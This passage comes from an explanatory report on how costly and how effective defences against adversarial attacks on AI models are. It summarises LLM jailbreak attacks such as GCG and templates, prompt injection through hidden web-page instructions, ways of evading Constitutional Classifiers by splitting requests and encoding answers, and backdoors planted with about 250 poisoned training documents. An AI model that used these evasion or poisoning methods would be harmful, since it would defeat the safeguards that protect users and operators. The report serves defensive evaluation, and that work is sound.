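Here $D$ is the compute used for adversarial training, $A$ is the compute the attacker then needs for one input, $k$ is a constant and $s$ is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, doubling $D$ doubles $A$, so the success rate stays at 2% if both sides double their compute. With a slope below 1, doubling $D$ less than doubles $A$. An attacker who also doubles their compute then has more than they need, so the success rate rises.

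If the slope were 0.5, doubling the training compute would raise the compute an attacker needs by only 41%, and the defender would need four times the training compute to double it. The slopes were below 1 for every model size tested, though Howe and colleagues show them only as lines on charts. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage when the attack differed from the one used in training.

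In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier stage of the same research, Gleave (2024) said that the attacker's and defender's costs grew in proportion, which would be a slope of 1. He also said that the defender had to spend orders of magnitude more than the attacker. The slope doesn't show this difference, and a buyer needs to know both.

The comparison is less one-sided once the defender's cost is spread over many attacks. $D$ is a one-off cost, while $A$ is the cost of attacking a single input. A spammer who prepares a separate attack for each of 10,000 emails pays $A$ 10,000 times. The attacker regains the advantage if one string of text works on many inputs, because that also spreads the cost of finding the string.

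### Why larger models might favour the defender

The slope stays below 1 for each model, but with the same amount of adversarial training compute, an attacker needed more compute to break a larger model. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

One likely reason is that every step of an attack requires more computation on a larger model. Larger models also learned more from each attacked example, so they needed fewer rounds of training to become equally robust, although those rounds took more compute in total. Their protection also held up better when the attack changed slightly. When the hostile text appeared nine-tenths of the way through the message instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones often lost much of it. No model was reliably protected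 when the text appeared at the beginning.

A buyer can't count on this trend yet, because it comes from a few tasks and relatively small models. Larger models also cost more to run. The largest Pythia model needs about 90 times as much arithmetic per query as the 124-million-parameter one, so using it only for robustness would be expensive. Gleave adds that larger models are more valuable to attackers, who may be willing to spend more on attacking them.

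### The price of a successful attack

Most tests measure how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of tries, but a try with GCG takes far more computation than one with a stock template. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measured attackers' effort in FLOPs. After each try, they recorded the average compute used per request and the share of requests for which the attack had succeeded. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve.

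They tested ten models on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per attack, and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the average compute per request, in trillions of FLOPs, at which half of the requests had succeeded. "Not reached" means that the attack's success rate stayed below 50% in ten steps. For the tenth model, Qwen3 8B, they tested only attacks prepared on another model.

| Model | GCG | Rewording by a second model | Templates |
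|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| After training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
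| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The four Tulu 3 rows are the same model at successive stages of training. It was most robust after it had learned from example answers, when templates succeeded on 50% of requests. Later training undid part of this protection, and by the end templates succeeded on 90%. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, even if the fine-tuning had nothing to do with safety.

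Attacking the largest Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much compute as attacking the smallest with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Most of the increase for GCG came from the larger model's size. It has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 14 times the arithmetic, and the attack needed less than 50% more steps.

Extra safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3 4B. Within ten steps, the success rate of attacks reworded by a second model fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings GCG produces.

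The protection also varied by subject, so an average over all categories can hide the result for the one that matters most to a buyer. With templates, harassment and bullying requests took the most compute for this model, about five times as much as cybercrime requests, which took the least. In cybercrime and some other categories, attackers got more successes per unit of compute from the model with extra safety training than from the original.

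These figures are more useful for comparing attacks than for measuring how much compute each one takes. By the paper's own formula, judging one answer with a model takes about 30 trillion FLOPs, more than several of the totals in the table. Running times are a better guide to cost. A GCG test on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, which at $3 an hour is 5 to 15 cents per request. The other attacks took up to an hour, or no more than 1.5 cents per request.

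Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, as designers of other secure systems do. None of the models came close to making attacks that expensive. Making a one-cent attack 20 times as expensive might discourage someone who needs millions of harmful answers, but not someone who needs one. The defender's position is probably worse than these results suggest, because the attacks were not adapted to particular models and GCG ran for only ten steps, whereas Howe and colleagues ran it for up to 128.

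Attackers can also do the most compute-intensive part of the attack on a small model. GCG strings prepared on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on Qwen3 8B for 15% of requests. The success rate soon stopped rising, so more compute would not have helped, but the attacker did not need access to the larger model's internals.

### Paying for longer reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the operator can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes a model more robust to attacks. They used two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train them against the attacks.

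In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore the text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another test, the model looked up facts on a web page containing hidden instructions to output a particular word. In many of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few, it rose at first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

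More reasoning was a much less reliable defence against harmful requests. Whether an answer breaks a safety policy is often a matter of judgement, and attackers kept finding wordings that a model could answer without clearly violating the policy. More reasoning doesn't remove that ambiguity, although it does help a model apply a clear rule.

Unlike most defences, longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too, so the term for lost accuracy in the cost formula can be negative. But it makes every query slower and more expensive. If a model normally writes 200 words and reasons for another 2,000 first, it generates 11 times as much text. A company that already pays for long reasoning to get better answers gets any extra robustness at no additional cost.

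More reasoning also had a limited effect against attacks on images. Attacks made for other models succeeded 46% of the time against a version of o1 that accepts images, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that a model must already be fairly robust before more computation helps. If an attack stops the model from making sense of the image, the model has nothing reliable to reason about.

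They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker used PGD to make the model misname an object's shape, colour or texture. The defender added a sentence telling the model to trust a written description over the image, and repeated the description up to five times. This is a crude way to use more computation. The table shows the average number of attack steps needed, with a budget of 64/255:

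| Adversarial training | No instruction | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The instruction helped the most robust model far more than the others. Most of the gain came from including the description once, and the later increase was not much larger than the statistical uncertainty. With a smaller budget of 16/255, the lightly trained model also benefited, with the number of steps rising from 18.8 to 27.2. None of this slows the attacker much, since even 63 steps of PGD take little time.

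A second experiment used 200 images that other researchers had altered to mislead commercial chatbots. The models answered either directly or after reasoning for up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words):

| Adversarial training | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
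| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues report that reasoning produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy on attacked images only for the two adversarially trained models. But the gain was 6.5 percentage points with no adversarial training and 9.5 with light training, a difference of only six images. The results for two much larger models without adversarial training are more convincing evidence that this training matters. Reasoning raised accuracy from 27.0% to 27.5% for the model with 90 billion parameters and from 13.0% to 18.0% for the one with 72 billion. A model designed for long reasoning also gained substantially only after light adversarial training of the part that processes images.

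The table suggests that a buyer should pay for adversarial training first. The light version raised accuracy on attacked images by 18 points, about twice the gain from adding reasoning afterwards, and its cost doesn't recur with every query. It lowered accuracy on clean images by eight points, but adding reasoning more than made up for that loss. All these results concern attacks through images, so they don't show that the same order of spending is best for text.

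Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made small open models more robust when attackers couldn't see the reasoning, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could. This is probably because longer reasoning has more places where harmful material can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract it, and a model that uses tools may act on a bad intermediate step before it reaches an answer.

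### Screening the conversation

A company can check a model's inputs and outputs instead of making the model more robust. One simple check uses a language model to measure how improbable a message is, since strings produced by the GCG attack are usually gibberish. Howe and colleagues tried this on 21 messages altered by another attack, BEAST. The attack made the most improbable passage more improbable in only two of them, and ordinary messages varied so much that any threshold would have missed many attacks or blocked many harmless messages.

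A trained classifier can recognise harmful content more directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in which one classifier checks users' messages and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and use a language model to generate training examples from it. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new examples without retraining the chatbot.

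The first version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported two weaknesses in it. Attackers could split a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question. The researchers removed much of this vulnerability with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It used about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers.

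They then reduced the cost in two stages. The first was a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. If the small classifier costs a third as much to run as the large one, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

or less than half the cost of using the large classifier every time. Because the small classifier only passes conversations on and doesn't refuse them, it can afford many false alarms. With newer models and other improvements, the whole cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

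The second saving came from a linear probe, which uses numbers that the chatbot has already computed while writing its answer. At each word or part of a word, the probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi + b)$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of the chatbot's internal values, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the conversation is harmful. Because this is a weighted sum, it takes almost no computation compared with running another language model. In training, the researchers averaged the score over several neighbouring words so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. In the final system, the probe screens everything, then the probe and a separate classifier together check whatever the first screening flags.

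The 23% is the only published overhead in this table. The other values in that column are estimates from the reported cost ratios, and they are rough because the systems protected different chatbots.

| System | Extra computing | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 23% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | about 35% | 2 | 226,000 |
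| Two-stage cascade | about 6% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probes | about 1% | lowest rate of the four | – |

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Suppose answering a query costs one cent, and so does a wrongful refusal. Over a million queries, the first version would cost $2,300 in computing and at most $38 in wrongful refusals, while the final system would cost roughly $90 in computing and $5 in wrongful refusals. The classifiers screen for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so biologists and chemists are probably the customers most likely to trigger them by mistake. A company serving them should assume a higher cost for refusals.

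The evidence on robustness comes from people Anthropic recruited to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. The test used eight questions about such weapons. The attackers found two serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier. At the earlier rate, they would have found only about four in that number of queries, so the difference could be luck. They found five in the cascade, about half the 10 or 11 expected at the earlier rate. This makes a real improvement more likely, although the questions and rewards had changed by then. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a method that drew out answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

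Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Even so, screening raised the cost of an attack much more than the safety training in the previous tests did. Complete jailbreaks of the first version took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one found for the exchange classifier took 100. At $50 an hour, that is $1,350 and $5,000, compared with a few cents for an automated attack on a small open model. The comparison is rough, because a universal jailbreak is harder to find than a way to get one request answered, and whoever finds one can reuse or share it.

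Evading the classifiers can also make the chatbot's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on difficult science questions, using two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

### Filtering a growing training set

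Screening conversations won't necessarily stop a backdoor planted during training, especially if the trigger and the resulting output look harmless to the classifier. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, so the attacker's cost stayed the same. The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, and a defender who checks every document would have to pay to check all of it.

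The cost is easy to estimate. A filter with $N_f$ parameters takes about $2N_fD$ FLOPs to read $D$ tokens, and training a model with $N$ parameters on the same text takes about $6ND$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{filtering}}{\text{training}} = \frac{N_f}{3N}$$

The price of filtering rises with the amount of text, but its share of the training bill falls as the model grows, provided the filter stays the same size. At the computing prices used above, these are the costs for the training sets of the two model families that Howe and colleagues tested:

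| Training text | Filter with 100 million parameters | Filter with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 300 billion tokens | $300 | $21,000 |
| Qwen2.5, 18 trillion tokens | $18,000 | $1.3 million |

Anyone who can afford to train a language model can also afford a small filter, and can reuse the filtered text to train other models. Making the filter accurate enough is harder. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant the backdoor, so a filter that removed 60% of a batch of 250 would probably be enough. But writing more documents costs the attacker very little, and if the attacker added 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96%.

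False alarms also grow with the training set. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text, which implies about 156 million documents of similar length. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag 156,000 of them. Discarding these would lose only 0.1% of the training text, which hardly matters, but having people read them at a minute each would take 2,600 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $130,000, more than seven times the cost of running the small filter over all of Qwen2.5's training text.

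The poisoned documents in those experiments contained gibberish, which a filter for improbable text would probably detect. A backdoor taught through fluent, plausible documents would be harder to find, and even a larger filter might miss it. Before paying for a larger filter, a developer could plant a few hundred poisoned documents of each kind in a sample of the training text and count how many the small filter removes.

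## Checking the cost and robustness figures in a defence paper

A buyer who can already run a defence can test it well by planting known attacks. Before then, the buyer usually has only a paper to go on, and the figures in defence papers are often too high. Readers can spot signs of many of these errors without running any code.

### Nine defences re-tested

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that do extra optimisation for every query, either to clean the image or to adjust the model. The figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which was tested at only 2/255. Times are given as multiples of the base model's time, where the base model is the same classifier without the defence.

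| Defence | What it does for each query | Time | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes image features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| ATLD+ | Moves the image towards what a second network rates as clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary | Makes the model more confident in its first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
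| AID-Purifier | Alters the image until a detector rates it as unattacked | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| HD | Raises the model's error for all classes at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects values inside the network | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP | Denoises ten noisy copies and averages the answers | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Attack reversal | Restores natural structure by comparison with other images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
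| SOAP | Alters the image until two versions of it get the same answer | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The last column is the one to look for first in any paper. Five of the defences used an adversarially trained base model, and none of the five improved on it. HD's reported 65.70% is only 2.7 points above the 63.0% its base model keeps with no defence. The other four started from a base model with little or no robustness. ADP added the most, 33.7 points, but it takes 176 times as long as its base model and is still far less robust than HD's base model alone.

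Some of the losses, such as SODEF's 17 images out of 1,000, are small enough to be chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that these defences failed to help than that they did harm, except for AID-Purifier, which lost 5.5 points.

Most later re-tests of similar defences have had similar results, including those of the purifiers CLIPure and MimicDiffusion. The hybrid version of TARO may be an exception, but independent researchers have not yet tested it.

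### Signs of a weak attack

An attack that uses more information or computation should do at least as much damage as one that uses less. If it does less damage, the test is probably flawed.

The paper on attack reversal reported higher accuracy under AutoAttack (67.79%) than under a simpler attack (63.83%). The researchers had made the adversarial examples by attacking the base model, then tested the defence on them. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the model, so attacking a robust base model yields mostly clean images. The test of SODEF had the same fault. The defence's accuracy was 60.9% on the images AutoAttack returned, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used the most damaging change found for each image, whether or not it had fooled the base model.

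In the SOAP paper, the single-step attack often beat projected gradient descent (PGD), which suggests that the gradients were misleading. The researchers who re-tested SOAP averaged gradients over the intermediate images it produces and ran 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

The paper on the anti-adversary defence tested it against an attack that uses only the model's output labels. The attack lowered accuracy from 88.0% on clean images to 86.0%, both with and without the defence. An attack that barely affects the base model can't show whether a defence works. A better attack of the same kind, with 10,000 queries per image, lowered accuracy to 66.6% in both cases.

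A claim that an adaptive attack is impossible also deserves suspicion. The paper that proposed the closed-loop control defence argued that the gradients needed for such an attack were too hard to compute, and reported 50% accuracy against an attack that ignored the defence. When researchers rebuilt the defence to re-test it, the same attack reduced accuracy to 34.5%. They then crudely approximated the gradients by using only the final pass through the network, which reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version of this attack reduced it to 5.6%.

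### Whether anyone measured the speed

Branch and colleagues describe their purifier, PureVQ-GAN, as more than 50 times faster than purifiers that refine an image in hundreds of steps, but they give no timings. They argue that their method needs only one pass through a network, which supports the speed claim only if that pass takes about as long as one refinement step.

PureVQ-GAN builds on an earlier purifier, PureGen, which has a 150-step energy-based version and a 75-step diffusion version. To be 50 times faster than the diffusion version, a PureVQ-GAN pass can take at most one and a half times as long as a diffusion step. It is uncertain whether a purifier with 300 million parameters is that fast. The claimed speedup is more plausible against the energy-based version, because each of its steps needs a backward pass as well as a forward one.

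Even if the reported speed-up per image is correct, total purification time might not fall. PureGen purifies each training image once, whereas PureVQ-GAN purifies it again in every epoch. Over 100 epochs, PureVQ-GAN would take twice as long in total even at 50 times the speed per image.

A measured running time is useful only if the paper also gives the hardware and batch size. DiffPure's time per CIFAR-10 image fell about 25-fold when Kassis and colleagues purified 128 images together instead of one at a time.

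### Missing costs and borrowed baselines

Branch and colleagues trained their purifier for 100 epochs but do not report how long that took. The purifier has about 27 times as many parameters as the ResNet-18 classifiers it protects, so training it could easily take more compute than training a classifier. They trained it on the same dataset that it later purified, so a buyer who follows their method would pay for training again with each new dataset instead of only once. A smaller purifier might avoid much of this expense, because accuracy improved only slightly beyond 50 million parameters. PureGen's timing table also leaves out the purifier's training.

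Defence papers also often leave tuning out of their cost figures. The study that produced Bartoldson and colleagues' record CIFAR-10 model used about seven times as much computing as training the model itself did.

PureVQ-GAN probably takes most of its figures for other defences from PureGen, since they match to two decimal places. Reusing figures is reasonable if the data, attacks and training are the same. It is misleading when the attacks differ, as in NADD's comparison with older purifiers, which had faced a stronger attack.

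The references for baselines are worth checking. PureVQ-GAN's reference for EPIc leads to a paper about serving language models efficiently, and its reference for FrieNDs leads to a paper about privacy. The accuracy figures may still be right, but a reader can't trace them through these references.

Readers can also check whether a paper's figures are plausible together. Branch and colleagues report that restored images score above 40 decibels for fidelity. That implies a typical error of less than 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, which seems too accurate for images rebuilt from 72 bytes each. Readers should know how they measured fidelity before relying on the unusually high clean accuracy.

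### What it costs to attack a slow defence

An attack with $K$ steps on an ordinary classifier takes the equivalent of about $2K$ forward passes. If a defence makes each pass $r$ times as slow, and the attacker averages every gradient over $m$ random runs, the total is about

$$2Kmr$$

A 20-step attack on an undefended model takes 40 passes through the model. If a defence is 100 times as slow and each gradient needs 20 runs, the same attack takes as much computation as 80,000 of those passes. Researchers who need to test hundreds of images on several versions of the defence are therefore under pressure to test less thoroughly.

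The re-testers also had to limit the computing demands of their tests. They made their attacks on HD with five defence steps instead of the full 20. For attack reversal, they processed 50 images at a time instead of 512 so that the test would fit on one graphics card. On a dataset of house numbers, a longer attack lowered AID-Purifier's accuracy from 29.1% in the main test to 25.0%. The re-tested figures in the table are therefore still upper bounds.

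A graph of accuracy against attack steps shows whether accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped. The accuracy of the image codec CRDR was still falling between 50 and 100 steps, so a test that stopped at ten overstated its robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot similar curves for language models, with FLOPs in place of steps. These graphs take little extra computation, because researchers can record accuracy at intervals during one long attack.

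A second graph, plotting robust accuracy against cost per query, would help buyers more. They could rule out at a glance any defence that is both more expensive and less robust than another, as ADP was in 2022.

### How many images, and what the ± means

If a test uses $n$ images and finds accuracy $p$, the true value usually lies within this distance of it, in 95% of such tests:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

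| Images tested | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 | ±12 points |
| 128 | ±9 points |
| 512 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1 point |

A two-point advantage measured on 128 images is very weak evidence that one defence is better than another. Testing both defences on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but a reader can calculate how much more precise only if the paper gives the number of images on which exactly one defence failed.

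The margin printed in a paper may leave out the uncertainty from testing a limited number of images. Croce and colleagues give ADP's accuracy as 33.7% ± 0.54. The 0.54 is the variation between five evaluations of the same 1,000 attacked images, which shows how much the defence's randomness changes the measured accuracy. The uncertainty from testing only 1,000 images is about ±2.9 points.

### Finding a hidden worst class

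Branch and colleagues give only an average and a standard deviation for the Narcissus attack, not the result for the worst class. With those two numbers and the number of classes, $n$, a reader can still work out a limit:

$$\text{worst class} \le \text{average} + \sqrt{n-1}\times\text{standard deviation}$$

With ten classes, the highest class can be at most 3 standard deviations above the average. FrieNDs has an average poison success rate of 8.32% and a standard deviation of 22.30 points, so its worst class could be as high as 75%. In PureGen's detailed results, it is 71.76%. PureVQ-GAN has an average of 1.64% and a standard deviation of 0.91 points, so no class can be above about 4.4%, assuming the standard deviation measures differences between classes, as it appears to for FrieNDs. The missing worst-class figure therefore doesn't hide a serious problem here, but a large standard deviation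 next to a small average is a reason to ask for the full results.

### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported for it. It also lists the model's architecture, where the paper appeared and whether the model was trained on extra data, and it flags results for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

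The leaderboard has no column for compute, so the architecture is the best clue to how much compute a query takes. The third-placed system on the CIFAR-100 list runs two networks, a ResNet-152 and a WideResNet-70-16. It has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leader, a single WideResNet-70-16. Many buyers would gladly give up about one point of robust accuracy for about eight points of clean accuracy, but the list doesn't show how much compute the second network adds.

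Training costs are even harder to find. The extra-data column has a cross for the top-ranked entry, indicating no extra data, but a note below the title mentions 50 million synthetic images. The column evidently doesn't count generated images.

The lowest reported accuracy is a better guide than the AutoAttack figure. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse scores 44.78% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it reduced this to 42.25%, slightly below the accuracy of the model it is built on. The two figures are identical for 34 of the 38 entries, which could mean that AutoAttack was accurate or that nobody has published a stronger attack.

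Croce and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, models that use randomness and models that optimise during a query. These rules make the results of a standard attack more trustworthy, but they also exclude most diffusion purifiers and randomised smoothing. A defence's absence from RobustBench is therefore no evidence against it. A buyer comparing a purifier with an adversarially trained model needs to find a fair test elsewhere.

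### Comparing training time with time to failure

Some researchers have proposed putting cost into the measure of robustness itself. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, define a score that compares the two sides' time:

$$\text{score} = \frac{t_{\text{train}}}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

The score's numerator is the total training time divided by the number of training images. Its denominator is the expected time until an attack on one image succeeds. The estimate of this expected time comes from survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to predict how long patients will live. Each setting, such as the number of layers or the size of the attacker's change, multiplies the expected time by a factor fitted to the test results. The paper treats a model as broken if its score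 is above 1, because attacking it then takes less time per image than training it.

In tests of the method on ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and four simple defences, such as adding noise or rejecting uncertain answers, deeper networks lasted slightly longer under attack, but mostly because they took longer to run. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists time until an attacker succeeds as a security measure, with the caveat that it depends on how one defines success.

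The ratio of training time to attack time can be misleading. Suppose training takes 0.07 seconds per image and an attack takes 0.5 seconds. The score is 0.14, which looks safe even though an attacker needs only half a second. If adversarial training takes nine times as long and raises the attack time to 0.6 seconds, the score rises to 1.05, and the model counts as broken even though it is now harder to attack.

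A follow-up, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024), converts the times into money and energy by multiplying them by the hardware's hourly price and power use. The researchers compared three types of Nvidia chip on a budget of $1,000. More powerful chips shortened training, but the extra money and power far outweighed the small gains in accuracy. The follow-up also measures training time per image over a single epoch, whereas the original measures it over the whole run. A model trained for 50 epochs would score 50 times lower under the new definition.

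In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which includes both papers, Meyers (2025) concludes that inexpensive, low-precision hardware can make models more robust without lowering accuracy. The evidence is thin because the hardware comparison used a single-step attack on 100 images at a time. A buyer would learn more from the training time and attack time, published separately with their prices, than from the ratio.

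### Planting canaries in the training set

An average can also hide individual images that are very easy to attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for such weaknesses by adding canaries (images with false labels) to the training set. The method comes from privacy testing in machine learning.

An auditor might relabel a photograph of a truck as a car and then train the model with its usual defence. If the trained model classifies the photograph as a car, the auditor looks for a small change to the image that switches the output to "truck". The smaller the change needed, the less robustly the model has learned the false label.

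To choose canaries, the auditor first trains a reference model on the correct labels. The false label is the reference model's second choice. The margin $m(x)$ is the gap between its scores for the true label and that second choice, and the auditor picks images with the lowest values of

$$m(x) - \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$$

The second term estimates how far an attacker could reduce the margin within the budget ε.

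On CIFAR-10, Jung and Szyller relabelled 500 images, or 1% of the training set. A ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training learned 67.4% of the false labels, and the audit reversed 91.10% of those using perturbations of at most 8/255. An ordinary attack on correctly classified test images succeeded only 36.82% of the time. With TRADES, the audit reversed 64.29%, although the two models' robust accuracies differed by no more than two points.

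A control experiment suggests that the gap between 91.10% and 36.82% is less alarming than it looks. The researchers matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class that was about equally close to being misclassified. The model gave the second-choice answer for 23.8% of these images, and 99.16% of those answers could be turned back into the correct one. It is easier to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong. The audit is more convincing for comparing training methods than for measuring hidden risk.

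It also tested certificates from randomised smoothing. Canaries had an average certified radius of 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary images. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, so the guarantees held.

The quickest version of the audit adds less than a minute of computing. Choosing 500 images and false labels at random took 19 seconds, and attacking them took 36 seconds. But the adversarially trained model learned only 3% of these random labels, which left 15 canaries to test. Choosing better canaries requires the reference model, which took 1 hour and 22 minutes to train, or about $4 at $3 an hour. Moving the canaries closer to the model's decision boundary makes the audit stronger, but each round requires retraining, which took 2 hours and 19 minutes for TRADES.

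A buyer with a finished model also has to train a copy with canaries in it. Deploying the copy would be unwise, because clean accuracy fell from 84.22% to 81.16% in the main test. Jung and Szyller have not tried the method on purifiers. Since the control images were so easy to push across the boundary, a first check that needs no retraining would be to rank ordinary test images by the same formula and attack the lowest-scoring ones.

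### What a paper should report

Code and trained models matter as much as any single figure. Croce and colleagues had to rebuild HD from its description, and guess some of the settings for closed-loop control. A paper that also gives the following lets a buyer judge most claims without repeating the work:

- the measured time per query with and without the defence, along with the hardware, batch size and FLOPs
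- the cost of training any purifier or filter, the cost of tuning, and which of these recur with new data
- clean and robust accuracy for the base model alone, and for an adversarially trained model that costs about as much to run
- the attack's budget, steps, restarts, averaged runs and tries per image, and whether its gradients pass through the whole defence
- a graph of accuracy against attack effort, continued until it levels off
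- the number of images tested, the margin of error, and the result for the worst class
- which baseline figures the researchers measured themselves and which they copied, with the source and attack for each copied figure

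## Deciding whether the extra cost is justified

Whether a defence is worth its price depends partly on how much attacks would cost without it, and on whether a change elsewhere in the system would stop them for less. A buyer needs to know both, even with complete and accurate figures for the defence itself.

### Whether the model has to be robust

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't need a robust model yet. They start by comparing errors. A normal model has accuracy $A$, a robust one has accuracy $A-z$, and attackers send a share $p$ of all queries. Every attack on the normal model succeeds. The robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on any others, which is far better than real robust models manage. If all wrong answers cost the same, the robust model comes out ahead only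 if

$$z < Ap$$

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of queries are attacks, the robust one must be more than 94.05% accurate to be worth using. The CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench lose 7.9 points of accuracy on average, so by this rule they would be justified only if attackers sent more than about one query in 12.

The defence must also recover its training costs. If these come to $t$ per query, the defence is worthwhile only if each wrong answer costs more than $t/(Ap-z)$. If the robust model in the example loses only half a point and its training adds 0.02 cents per query, each wrong answer must cost more than about 4.4 cents.

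Raff and colleagues therefore look for cheaper ways to make attacks rarer. They reviewed eight well-known cases and found that changes outside the model would have dealt with most of them. Criminals defrauded a Chinese government tax office of $77 million by passing a face check with stolen photographs and deepfakes. Registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have been safer than any face recognition model. Researchers have made a sound that fools a speaker-verification system, but it would be little use if the system accepted calls only from registered phones. A printed patch on a hat can defeat face recognition, but it makes the wearer conspicuous.

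They do recommend a robust model for the antivirus program Cylance, because anyone could install it at home and take it apart to find out what its model treated as safe. They also recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They expect the need to spread as companies improve the rest of their security and attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest way in.

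### Objections to leaving the model alone

Gmail is a strong counterexample. It uses a small model called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and send the file to the right malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files. Fooling Magika was easier than fooling the specialised scanner behind it. With Gmail's permission, they also got a malicious file through the whole system to their own account, although they had to get round some other checks too.

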